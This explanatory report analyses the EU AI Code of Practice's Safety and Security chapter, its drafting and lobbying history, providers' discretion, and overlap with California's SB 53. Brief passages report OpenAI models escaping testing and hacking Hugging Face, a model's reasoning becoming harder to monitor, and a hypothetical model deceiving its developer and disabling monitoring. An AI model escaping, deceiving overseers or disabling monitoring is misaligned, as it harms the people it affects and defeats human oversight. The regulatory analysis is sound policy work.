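Participants included AI developers, other businesses, rightsholders, academics, civil society groups and member states. At the working group meetings, the chairs invited some of them to speak and took questions from the rest, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Participants could also fill in a survey, with one response per organisation. The form for the first draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, allowed 2,000 characters for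 answers on transparency and copyright but only 500, or about 80 words, for answers on the list of systemic risks. Participants who needed more space could attach documents.

The chairs also held workshops just for model developers. Article 56 of the Act gives some basis for this, since it lets the AI Office invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society and academics "may support the process".

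In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued that large technology companies had used privileged access to weaken the Code. The AI Office had promised participants an "inclusive and transparent process". In March, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) had announced that the chairs planned dedicated workshops for civil society and downstream industry.

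Access was clearly unequal, at least early on. When the chairs described their consultation in the second draft, they listed workshops for providers but none for civil society. Developers know best how their own testing works, which was a practical reason to meet them but not a reason to meet the other groups later. Unequal access doesn't show who changed the text, though, and the drafts are better evidence of that.

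### How the text changed

The table compares the four versions on the points that people argued about most.

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory risks | Six, including discrimination | Five, including "large-scale, illegal discrimination" | Four, without discrimination | The same four |
| External evaluation before release | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | Only if the company can't show that its model adds no risk, or lacks the expertise to assess it | For every identified risk, with exceptions for models as safe as an accepted one and for failed searches | Much the same as the third draft |
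| Publication | Safety reports | The Framework and Model Reports "at a minimum" | The same documents, or summaries of reports, but only "where necessary" | Summaries, "if and insofar as necessary" |
| Level of prescription | 17 measures, with little detail | 19 commitments, with performance indicators | 16 commitments, no indicators | 10 commitments, no indicators |

*European Commission Releases First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Latham & Watkins, 2024) covers the first draft's six types of risk, which included discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. The second draft made automated AI research part of a broader risk, loss of human oversight, so only discrimination was dropped from the list. The third draft still told companies to consider discrimination when they looked for further risks, but they no longer had to treat it as systemic.

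The table's phrase on external evaluation comes from the first draft, as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. The second draft weakened the provision considerably, and the third tightened it. If Alder, the invented model from earlier sections, resembled a competitor's model already on the EU market, its developer might have avoided outside testing under the second draft by pointing to that resemblance. Under the third, the developer would also have needed to know enough about the competitor's design, capabilities and safeguards, which it rarely would.

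The second draft would have required companies to publish their Frameworks and Model Reports, or similar documents such as system cards, with redactions where justified. One of its indicators gave them five days after a model's release to do so. The third draft required publication only where necessary, and the final text reduced what they had to publish to summaries.

The performance indicators were measurable targets, such as defining an unacceptable level for 100% of identified risks. A company could have met that target with badly chosen levels, so dropping such indicators did not necessarily weaken the text. The drop in the number of commitments also exaggerates the change, because the chairs merged some of them. External assessment, for example, had its own commitment in the third draft and is now in an appendix.

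Two other changes gave companies more freedom in practice. The second draft called for risk tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". That would have made it easier to see which company accepted the most risk. The third draft dropped the common scale but still required companies to define at least one unacceptable tier for each mandatory risk. Under the final text, companies must define a tier that their model hasn't reached, but they don't have to label any tier unacceptable.

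The final text still asks a lot of companies, partly because the chairs expected it to apply to very few. They wrote in their statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have to assess systemic risk. Epoch AI's list of models above the compute threshold names twelve developers, which suggests the assumption was reasonable in mid-2025. The chairs warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them no longer among the most advanced.

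### What each side asked for

Industry groups objected most strongly to external testing. According to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* (2025), some technology associations responded to the third draft by saying that "serious issues remain", and named copyright, transparency and "burdensome" external risk assessments. Google and Meta later criticised the final text.

The German parliament's public lobbying register contains a more detailed set of demands, in an unsigned paper titled *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*. The paper argues that much of the safety section was too prescriptive and would divert engineers from safety work to paperwork, and that parts of the draft went beyond the AI Act. The table traces its main requests on systemic risk through to the final text.

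| Request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Remove six-monthly reports on whether the company follows its Framework and whether the Framework is adequate | The third draft removed them; the final text has yearly Framework reviews, and six-monthly Model Report updates for the most capable models |
| Remove targets for the percentage of engineering hours spent on certain work | The third draft dropped all performance indicators |
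| Set security goals instead of detailed rules | Partly met: the final text lists protections, but companies may replace them with others that achieve the same objective |
| Remove "non-restrictive" access for outside testers | The phrase went, but companies must still give some testers free access, including to a version with few safeguards |
| Assess only the model, not the products built on it | Refused |
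| Limit monitoring after release mainly to handling reports from other companies | Refused |

The paper is only one document, and many participants may have made the same requests that were met. But the table is a useful check on the claim that companies got whatever they wanted. They did best on paperwork and worst on the scope of the assessment.

Governments and other businesses applied pressure from outside the drafting process. In April 2025, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code. On 3 July, a week before the final text, more than 40 European companies published an open letter asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main obligations, including those for general-purpose models. Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI were among them, though Mistral later signed the Code. The Commission publicly refused the request the next day.

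Civil society groups, by contrast, wanted stricter rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, considered the safeguards in the third draft "considerably diluted" since the first. It objected to the narrower range of risks and the weaker protection for whistleblowers, but welcomed the stricter rule on external assessment. This mixed verdict broadly fits the drafts, which loosened some requirements and tightened others.

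Soder and Oueslati (2025) made the fullest case for outside testing in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a position statement published by the think tank Interface. They compared letting a company alone test its model to letting a student write and grade their own exam. They pointed out that EU law already requires outside checks on syringes, boilers and very large online platforms, and that AI is at least as hard to assess. They also argued that mandatory testing would help small European businesses, which build on large companies' models and have too little bargaining power to demand proof that those models are safe.

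This last argument is only a partial answer to the complaint that testing harms innovation. It applies to businesses that use models, but a European company that develops its own large model would have to pay for the tests, though Soder and Oueslati expect a bigger market for testing to lower the price.

Members of the European Parliament objected mainly to the shorter list of risks. In March 2025, several who had helped negotiate the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, that narrowing the law through a code of practice was dangerous and undemocratic. A coalition of civil society groups and academics later asked for more public transparency. A group of AI experts also called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, which the chairs endorsed.

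### Changes that companies demonstrably obtained

The second and third drafts contain notes in which the chairs explain what they changed and why. These notes are the best evidence of influence, because participants' survey responses are confidential and outsiders can't match them to the changes. In at least three cases, the chairs wrote that model providers were among those who asked for the change.

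The first concerns the timing of the Model Report. Providers worried that if they had to submit it before release, the AI Office might in effect have to approve each model. The chairs responded in the second draft by making the report due at release and only encouraging providers to send it two weeks earlier. The final text keeps that deadline but omits the encouragement from its reporting rules.

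Providers also complained that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. In the second draft, the chairs let them redact more commercial information and publish a system card instead.

The third case is the six-monthly reviews. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records that many participants, "in particular providers", expected these reviews to create paperwork without reducing risk enough to justify it. The chairs removed the check on whether a company had followed its Framework, and made reviews of the Framework yearly, or sooner after a major change. They also dropped a fixed six-monthly cycle for retesting models.

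The final text reversed some of these concessions to companies. The yearly review again covers whether a company has followed its Framework, and the most capable models again need an update every six months, though with exceptions. These changes came in the unpublished last round of drafting, and the chairs published no explanation for them.

Companies also won a temporary concession on outside testing. The third draft delayed the requirement until November 2025 because participants had argued that there were too few qualified evaluators, but the final text dropped the delay.

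### Changes with another explanation, or none

The chairs wrote that they had narrowed the list to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and that other laws dealt better with some of the risks they had dropped. They named the AI Act's own rules on AI systems, the EU's data protection law and its laws on digital platforms and markets. They did not attribute the removal of discrimination from the list to companies.

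This explanation is plausible because the Act defines systemic risk in the same narrow way. The unsigned lobbying paper doesn't mention discrimination or ask for a shorter list, although its general demand to keep closer to the Act would support the change. Companies may have asked for the change in their confidential responses or in the workshops. Without those records, nobody outside the process can show that they did, or that the chairs would have kept discrimination on the list if they hadn't.

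The link to lobbying is stronger for the rule that companies need to publish only where necessary. The chairs explained in March that they had made this change "to better align with the AI Act", which was close to the argument they had attributed to providers in December. They also acknowledged that publishing redacted reports was already common in the industry, which makes it less likely that the burden of publishing was the main reason. The most likely explanation is that the providers' legal argument persuaded them. But Article 55 doesn't mention publication, so the AI Office's lawyers could have raised the same point independently.

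The members of Parliament who later complained of last-minute cuts to transparency were only partly right, at least about the published drafts. The most important change, which made a general duty to publish conditional, had been public since March. The last round of drafting replaced full documents with summaries. The members may also have been thinking of an unpublished version with stronger rules.

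The chairs gave several reasons for dropping the performance indicators, including that some were easy to satisfy without improving safety and that some participants had mistaken them for compulsory requirements. Critics of prescriptive rules got what they wanted, but a strict regulator could share the first reason. The chairs also dropped the common scale for risk tiers, because it contradicted the freedom that the same measure gave companies to define their own tiers. They could have limited that freedom instead, so their explanation doesn't show why they chose flexibility.

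Civil society's influence is equally hard to prove. On 20 March 2025, Soder and Oueslati asked that companies search for an evaluator for four weeks before they could claim an exemption. The third draft, published nine days earlier, had called for a public search of at least two weeks. The final text gives 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example search period. This looks like a response, but the chairs may just have wanted consistent figures, since the chapter also gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for testing.

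Pressure from the US government had no clear effect on the text either. The Commission published the Code with the external testing that American companies disliked. The US objections may have made the final version milder, but the chairs mentioned only "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" when they presented it.

Some documented changes did not favour companies. The second draft set a 12-month period for keeping records of serious incidents, which several participants thought was too short. The chairs raised it to 36 months in the third draft, and the final text requires five years. The third draft also introduced fixed deadlines for reporting incidents, after participants had asked for clearer timelines.

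### Requests that failed

Companies' biggest defeat was on outside testing. Some participants had wanted it to be entirely voluntary, and providers had warned in the first round that strict rules would be premature and burdensome. The final text requires outside testing, with the two exceptions described earlier. Companies also failed to limit the assessment to the model itself.

Supporters of outside testing did not get everything they wanted either. Soder and Oueslati wanted only one exemption, for companies that could not find an evaluator. The chairs kept a second exemption, for models similar to one already accepted, to avoid repeating work. They had warned in the third draft that defining similar models too broadly could open "a big loop-hole".

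Civil society groups and members of Parliament did not get discrimination back on the mandatory list, and the coalition's late appeal for transparency did not restore the duty to publish full reports.

Whistleblower protection shrank with each version after the second draft. That draft had a separate commitment on it, which restated companies' duties under EU law, such as setting up confidential reporting channels. Some participants feared that a summary of the law would cause confusion if it differed from the original, while civil society groups and several small companies wanted to keep the reference. In the third draft, the chairs reduced the commitment to promises not to retaliate and to remind staff each year of any AI Office mailbox for reports. The final text has no separate commitment on whistleblowing and covers it under the measure on "healthy risk culture".

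The chairs were not satisfied with the remaining protection. On the day the Code came out, they asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel where people could report AI risks anonymously and have the same rights as whistleblowers who use national channels.

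## How much is left to the provider's own judgement?

A signatory makes most of the important judgements itself. It decides which extra risks are systemic, where its risk tiers begin and which changes to a model matter enough to reopen an assessment. The chapter limits this freedom mainly by making the signatory justify its choices, keep records of them and interpret every measure in light of its purpose. The AI Office can fairly easily show that a signatory's reasons are missing or contradict its own documents, but showing that a well-argued judgement was wrong is much harder.

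### Three decisions

| Decision | Words that leave room | Words that limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Is a risk outside the specified four systemic? | The company identifies systemic risks "based on" its own analysis of their nature and sources | It "will draw upon" the chapter's examples, apply three essential characteristics and resolve doubts "in good faith" |
| Where does a tier begin? | Tiers must be "appropriate" | Tiers must be "measurable", and the company must "justify" how using them keeps the risk acceptable |
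| Is a change to a model material? | "Materially", which the glossary does not define | The company must act on "reasonable grounds", and the chapter gives examples, such as access to new tools |

**Systemic risks.** The problem with the first decision starts with the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act institutionalises the uncertainty about systemic risk, rather than resolving it, by turning the term into a flexible legal category. The chapter's three essential characteristics repeat the Act's definition, so they are vague too.

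Concentration of power, one of the chapter's examples, shows how much discretion this leaves the provider. A company might ask whether its model could help a small group take control of a government by replacing officials who would refuse to cooperate. It could not reject this risk merely because it has never happened. But it could argue that governments adopt new software too slowly for the model to have a significant impact, and the chapter gives no test for deciding whether that argument is right.

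**Tiers.** In the earlier example, the second tier for cyber offence began when a model solved 50% of a set of tasks. The company could have put the line at 70%, or kept it at 50% and chosen harder tasks, which would be more difficult for an outsider to notice. Either way, it would need evidence that a model just below the line gives attackers little extra help. A company that chose 70% only because it expected its next model to score 60% would have no such evidence.

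*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) argues that the Code gives too little guidance on how to turn its requirements into a working risk management system. This is a fair criticism of the rules on tiers. But the paper also lists "unacceptable risk thresholds" among the requirements, although the final text does not require companies to label any tier unacceptable.

Measure 7.6 helps a company judge whether a change to its model is material. A change requires an early update to the Model Report only if it materially undermines the company's argument. But the exception that excuses unchanged models from the routine six-monthly update omits "materially" and requires that their capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed". A small change can therefore make the routine update necessary without triggering an early one, unless one of the other two exceptions applies.

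Suppose the developer of a hypothetical model, Alder, retrains it to sound warmer. Alder's hacking score stays the same, but users may now trust it more, which could increase the risk of manipulation. If the Model Report relied on a low persuasiveness score, the developer can repeat the test and compare the results. If the report argued only that Alder refuses to write propaganda, the developer could more easily call the change immaterial. A thin argument in the first report gives the developer more freedom later, so the AI Office has a reason to challenge such arguments early.

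### What does "appropriate" mean?

The word "appropriate" and its variants appear more than forty times in the chapter. Scenarios, tiers, safety margins, safeguards and monitoring must all be appropriate. Samwald and colleagues define the word as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk.

The Code's definition of "appropriate" is stricter than the everyday meaning. A suitable test must be able to reveal the risk. The word "necessary" gives a company grounds to refuse a test that would add nothing, but not to skip one it needs. The definition does not mention cost or launch dates, so a company could not call a five-day test appropriate just because it planned to release the model a week later. The chapter allows for proportionality, but it ties the depth of an assessment to the size of the risk.

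A measure can be appropriate if it follows best practice, matches the state of the art or is more innovative. "Best practice" means whatever providers of these models accept as best, so if they all accepted the same weak test, that test would qualify. Under Recital (a), however, appropriate measures will "often" have to match at least the state of the art, which goes beyond best practice. A simpler method is enough if the provider can use it to "conclusively" rule out the risk. For example, a model that fails every easy hacking task may not need the most advanced hacking test, but one that solves a third of them does.

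Three other rules narrow the company's options:

- **Purpose.** Recital (i), on interpreting every measure in light of its purpose, can help a company as well as constrain it, because an unusual method that achieves the purpose is easier to defend than a conventional one that doesn't.
- **Precaution.** Under the precautionary principle in recital (g), a company that has no reliable test for manipulation can't treat the absence of alarming results as reassuring. The recital doesn't specify how cautious the company has to be.
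- **Guidance.** Signatories agree to interpret the chapter in accordance with AI Office guidance, so even guidance that isn't legally binding limits what they can plausibly argue. The chapter's drafters, in a statement accompanying the European Commission's text, asked the office to keep issuing guidance as the technology develops.

Under Measure 10.1, the company must also keep records of its key decisions and its reasons for relying on a particular method, though it makes the first judgement about which decisions are "key".

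### Who inside the company decides?

Commitment 8 divides responsibility so that the people who benefit from a release are not the only ones judging its risks. The table applies the chapter's suggested arrangement to a model that scores just below a tier.

| Responsibility | Who holds it | What they might do |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or other independent body | Ask why the company chose such a small safety margin |
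| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them | Add safeguards or delay the release |
| Support and monitoring | An executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer | Assess the risk and challenge the owners' view of it |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar | Check whether the process is adequate and report to the board |

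This arrangement, which a company may adapt or replace, resembles the "three lines of defence" model of corporate risk management. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) had already applied that model to AI companies. It proposed that executives in charge of product development be ultimately responsible for managing the risks, with less responsibility given to the managers of individual products or research areas below them.

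The chapter does not specify who makes the final decision to release a model. The executives who own the risk are often the ones whose products depend on the release, and the chapter doesn't give the chief risk officer a veto. A company could follow the chapter fully and still let its head of product overrule the person who assessed the risk, but it would have to describe in the Model Report how it made the decision.

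The rest of Commitment 8 partly makes up for this. Measure 8.2 requires the company to give each role enough staff, money, information and computing power. A risk officer who has to ask the head of research for computing time can't easily check the research team's results. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture. Suggested signs of one include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which staff report that they feel comfortable raising concerns.

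On 28 October 2026, the European Commission published its study of how companies should interpret Commitment 8 and what they should prioritise. The study concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. It uses the usual methods of EU legal interpretation: the words' ordinary meaning, the surrounding text and related law, and the rule's purpose. It also applies the principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, under which a rule should have a practical effect. It compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries and uses the results to set implementation priorities for each measure and draw up a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

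These methods can give different answers, for example on whether a chief risk officer could report to the head of research. The wording only bars the risk officer from also being responsible for research, so a literal reading allows this. The surrounding text weighs against it, because Measure 8.3 refers to "sufficient independence" for staff who assess risk. The purpose of the rule also weighs against it, since a check is worth little if the person being checked can overrule it. Proportionality might justify a looser arrangement in a company of fifty people, but is unlikely to in one of five thousand.

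### The case against wide discretion

Companies have a conflict of interest when they judge their own products. Martino Lena (2026) raises a less familiar objection in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, arguing that many safety decisions, such as what counts as a conclusive test or when to stop testing, are value judgements that companies don't have to disclose as choices. Readers see a method and have no reason to ask whether the company could have chosen differently.

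Her clearest example comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When Astra refused a task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This was a cautious choice because it risks overstating the model's abilities instead of missing them. Martino Lena considers it defensible, but objects that the card does not distinguish it from a technical detail.

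Invented figures show how much such a choice can matter. Suppose a model attempts 100 hacking tasks, solves 40, fails 40 and refuses 20.

| How the company treats refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| As failures | 40% |
| Leaves them out | 50% |
| As successes | 60% |

If a tier begins at 50%, the model reaches it under two of the three rules. Changing the counting rule can therefore change the result without any further testing on those 100 tasks.

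Martino Lena's other examples are about decisions to release a model. According to the same system card, Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but OpenAI released it and treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, then committed a few days later to embedding outside evaluators in the company. She accepts that each decision may have been made in good faith, but argues that the public shouldn't have to depend on that.

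She proposes that the next version of the Code include a public taxonomy, owned by the regulator, of the points where companies have to make a value judgement. It could follow the Code's existing stages, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Companies would record what they decided at each point and the principles behind it. They could still decide as they liked, but the AI Office could see which companies were consistent outliers and ask why.

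The chapter already covers more of this than her argument suggests. In its Model Report, a company must explain how it scored its tests, how it elicited the model's abilities and what it assumed about the model's use. The AI Office should therefore be able to find out how the company counted refusals. The decision to stop elicitation is a better example of a gap. If three rounds raised a model's score from 30% to 38% and then to 44%, a company with a tier at 50% would have a reason not to run a fourth. It would have to describe the three rounds, but the chapter doesn't specifically require it to explain why it stopped there. A taxonomy could easily add that question, although companies might answer it with standard phrases.

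Some legal scholars object to the delegation itself. *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, a post on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, argues that the Act risks giving political discretion to bodies outside the EU legislature, and that the lack of objective criteria makes arbitrary decisions more likely. *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, an article in the European Journal of Risk Regulation, analyses the AI Act alongside the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. Under the relevant doctrine, which dates back to the EU court's 1958 *Meroni* judgment, lawmakers may delegate clearly defined powers that courts can review against objective criteria, but not wide discretion to choose between conflicting public interests.

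This objection applies more strongly to platforms, which may restrict lawful speech to protect something as contested as "civic discourse". Hardly anyone disputes that a biological attack is a harm, but people disagree about how much risk of one to accept in return for a model that speeds up medical research, which is a choice between public interests.

### The case for discretion

Fixed rules would become outdated quickly and could make companies less careful. Anthropic's models, for example, have already outgrown some tests. If the Code listed twelve compulsory tests, a company that passed them all could claim to have done its duty, even if its staff suspected a danger that the tests didn't cover. Under an open standard such as "appropriate", the company would have to investigate that danger.

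Providers also know their models best. They have the training data, the results of failed experiments and the engineers who noticed odd behaviour months before release. A regulator that prescribed every test would have less information, and might require an expensive test that the provider already knew to be uninformative. Recital (f) lets providers use better methods, and encourages wider adoption of alternatives that achieve equal or greater safety more efficiently.

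These are good reasons to let companies choose their methods, but weaker reasons to let them choose how much risk the public should bear, because understanding how a model works doesn't establish what probability of a disaster is tolerable. The chapter uses "appropriate" for both kinds of decision, which makes it easy to defend a value judgement as technical expertise.

### Could an authority show that a provider judged wrongly?

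Process failures are the easiest to prove. If a company has no written justification for its tiers, or its chief risk officer also runs product development, the AI Office can establish that from documents and then ask the company to defend its arrangement. Contradictions between a company's own statements are almost as easy to prove. If a company said in its Model Report that its argument would fail at a score of 45%, and then called a rise to 55% immaterial, the AI Office would have the report as its main evidence.

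Whether a risk is systemic is partly a question of law. The AI Office would only have to prove that the Act's definition covers the risk, even if the company had reasoned carefully. That could be difficult. Christoph Winter, director of the Institute for Law & AI and general editor of a Cambridge commentary on the Act, said that many of the Act's most consequential provisions on advanced AI allow more than one reasonable interpretation. A company that had chosen one of them in good faith would have a respectable defence until a court rejected that interpretation.

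Where a provider sets a risk tier is the hardest judgement to challenge, because neither the Act nor the chapter gives a correct answer to compare it with. The AI Office can run its own tests of what a model can do, but they can't determine how much capability is too much. Even a disaster wouldn't prove that the tier was set wrongly, since an event with a 1% chance sometimes happens.

The forecasts in each Framework offer a better check, because a company must estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. Suppose it gives a 10% chance of this happening within a year for each of the four specified risks, and it happens for three. If the four were independent, the chance of three or more would be about 0.4%. They aren't fully independent, because one much better model could pass several tiers at once, so the result would not prove that the company had been careless.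 But the safety margin must account for how accurate similar assessments have been, and the AI Office could reasonably insist on a wider one next time.

Comparing companies also helps, since a tier far looser than everyone else's needs a special explanation, but this fails if all the companies are too permissive. When a company's tiers are well documented, consistent with its forecasts and no looser than its competitors', the AI Office has little evidence to show that they are wrong.

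## How far do the EU duties overlap with California's SB 53?

SB 53, California's 2025 law on developers of the most advanced AI models, covers many of the same subjects as the Safety and Security chapter, so a company can write one framework for both. The EU requires far more testing and analysis, but most of the results go only to the AI Office, whereas companies must publish most of what California requires. Complying with one does not count as complying with the other.

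### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. A California Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) covers "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The total includes operations used in any later fine-tuning. Most of the law's duties apply only to "large frontier developers", who, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

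These duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
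- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. The framework must address ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the company's internal use of its own models. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

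The company must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card with the same information also meets the requirement.

The company must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

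Under SB 53, smaller frontier developers have to report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses, but they don't need a framework. The penalty clause applies only to large developers.

### The two regimes side by side

| | SB 53 | The EU chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Signatories with models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates; no minimum revenue |
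| Risks | Three kinds, and only above the casualty or damage threshold | Four specified risks, plus any others the company identifies as systemic |
| Evaluation methods | None prescribed | No compulsory test, but detailed rules on quality, elicitation and resources |
| External evaluators | Optional; the company discloses how far it used them | Required for each systemic risk, with two exceptions |
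| Acceptance decisions | The company describes its own thresholds and how it reviews safeguards before deployment | The company may proceed only if the risk meets its own criteria, with a safety margin |
| Incident deadlines | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Publication | The framework and a report on each new model | Summaries, where necessary |
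| Internal use | Summaries of risk assessments to the state, normally every three months | No separate regular report; how far the duties cover unreleased models is disputed |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation, through a lawsuit by the Attorney General | None for breaking the Code; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |

Few companies are publicly known to have a model above California's threshold. In its comparison *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS counted three such models in May 2026, all from xAI or OpenAI. The real number is probably higher, since Anthropic also publishes a framework to comply with SB 53.

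SB 53's revenue threshold excludes some companies that the EU covers. The well-funded start-up described earlier, with €20 million in turnover, could train a model well above 10^26 operations without having to write a framework for California.

The risks differ more than their names suggest. Both regimes cover cyberattacks, but California's definition requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. This would normally exclude an attack directed by a gang, even if the gang used a model to write its attack programs. The single-incident rule also excludes damage that builds up over many small attacks. In the ransomware scenario by Murray and colleagues, each successful attack cost about $815,000. Even 2,000 of them, costing about $1.6 billion in total, wouldn't count if they were separate incidents.

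According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, SB 53 was too narrow to cover an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho also reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, considers that a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but wanted a tougher law after the hack, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

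Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53 require an injury, a death or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It requires no harm, but the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. A hack that injures nobody and causes under $1 billion in damage will usually meet none of these conditions. The chapter's five-day category for serious cybersecurity breaches has no such damage threshold.

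### One company under both regimes

Alder, the invented model from earlier sections, was trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, so only the EU rules cover it. If its developer now has annual revenue of $3 billion and trains a successor, Birch, with 2 × 10^26 operations, both the EU and California rules cover Birch.

The developer could reuse much of its EU Framework. The Framework's risk tiers can serve as California's capability thresholds, and its sections on safeguards, security and internal responsibility would need little change. The developer would have to add its approach to incidents and internal use if the EU version didn't already cover them in enough detail.

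SB 53 doesn't require several of the most demanding parts of the EU process. The developer could omit the assessment of harmful manipulation, the risk scenarios, the safety margin and the forecast of when its models will pass the next tier. It wouldn't have to hire outside testers or update its report on Birch every six months. It also wouldn't have to give the state anything like the full Model Report, with its test samples and reasons for proceeding.

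California's main addition is compulsory publication. Under the chapter, the developer could decide that a summary of its Framework wasn't necessary, but SB 53 requires it to publish the framework itself on its website, where Europeans can read it too. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing that information.

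SB 53 also makes the company's own promises enforceable. Suppose the developer promises in its framework to give outside biologists 20 business days with each new model, then gives them five with Birch. California doesn't require outside testing, but the Attorney General could seek a penalty because the company broke its own framework. This gives companies a reason to make the public version of the framework vaguer than the one they send to the AI Office.

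SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It also specifically protects staff who work on these risks when they report dangers. The chapter has less detail on whistleblowers, though METR (2026) notes that a separate directive gives enforceable protection to employees with contracts under EU law.

The incident rules are the easiest place to make a mistake, because neither regime is always stricter:

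| What happens | Report under SB 53 | Report under the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers use Birch to plan an attack that destroys equipment at a power company, causing $200 million in damage | Probably none, because people directed the attack | Within 2 days |
| The developer loses control of Birch, and someone dies | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if others are in imminent danger | Within 10 days |
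| During ordinary work, Birch deceives its developer and disables monitoring, which materially increases catastrophic risk, but nobody is harmed | Within 15 days | Possibly none, unless it counts as a serious cybersecurity breach |

A company that followed only the EU deadlines would therefore miss some reports that California requires. The safest procedure is to check every incident against both definitions and use the shorter deadline when both apply.

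### How OpenAI and Anthropic combine them

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public document for both regimes, defines "systemic" risk to include both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks. The first part of its loss-of-control category, on models that people can't reliably direct or shut down, follows the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The second part, on models autonomously committing murder, assault, extortion or theft, comes from SB 53.

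Some parts still apply under only one regime. The rules on updating Model Reports cover only models subject to the AI Act. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53, while OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider in the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk there.

The combined wording is weakest on outside testing. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from external experts, including independent evaluators. That is enough for California, where outside testing is optional, but the chapter normally requires it. The public framework, which is also the one California can enforce, contains no firmer commitment, though the full EU Framework may.

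Anthropic also uses its Frontier Compliance Framework for both regimes. The framework covers harmful manipulation, although SB 53 does not require this. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that can go beyond the law or differ from it. This probably makes it harder for California to penalise Anthropic for departing from the voluntary policy, although SB 53's ban on misleading statements could still apply.

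### Does either regime recognise the other?

Before SB 53 passed, OpenAI proposed in a letter to Governor Newsom that California treat developers as compliant if they signed a parallel framework such as the Code, or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*).

The legislature didn't adopt this. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules that a company may follow instead of the state's, but only for incident reporting and only if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent. It has no such provision for foreign rules. Its duties also apply in addition to those under other laws, so following the Code doesn't remove any SB 53 duty.

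The EU doesn't recognise SB 53 either. Samwald and colleagues write that signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" where these cover the chapter's provisions, but a state law is not an international standard. A company that hasn't signed the Code could send the AI Office the documents it prepared for SB 53 as evidence of how it complies with Article 55. These would help on subjects such as security but leave gaps wherever SB 53 requires less.

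Companies can still avoid some repetition by using the same test results for the EU and California. SB 53 also allows the transparency report to be part of a larger document, so a company could meet that requirement by publishing a suitably redacted version of its EU Model Report.

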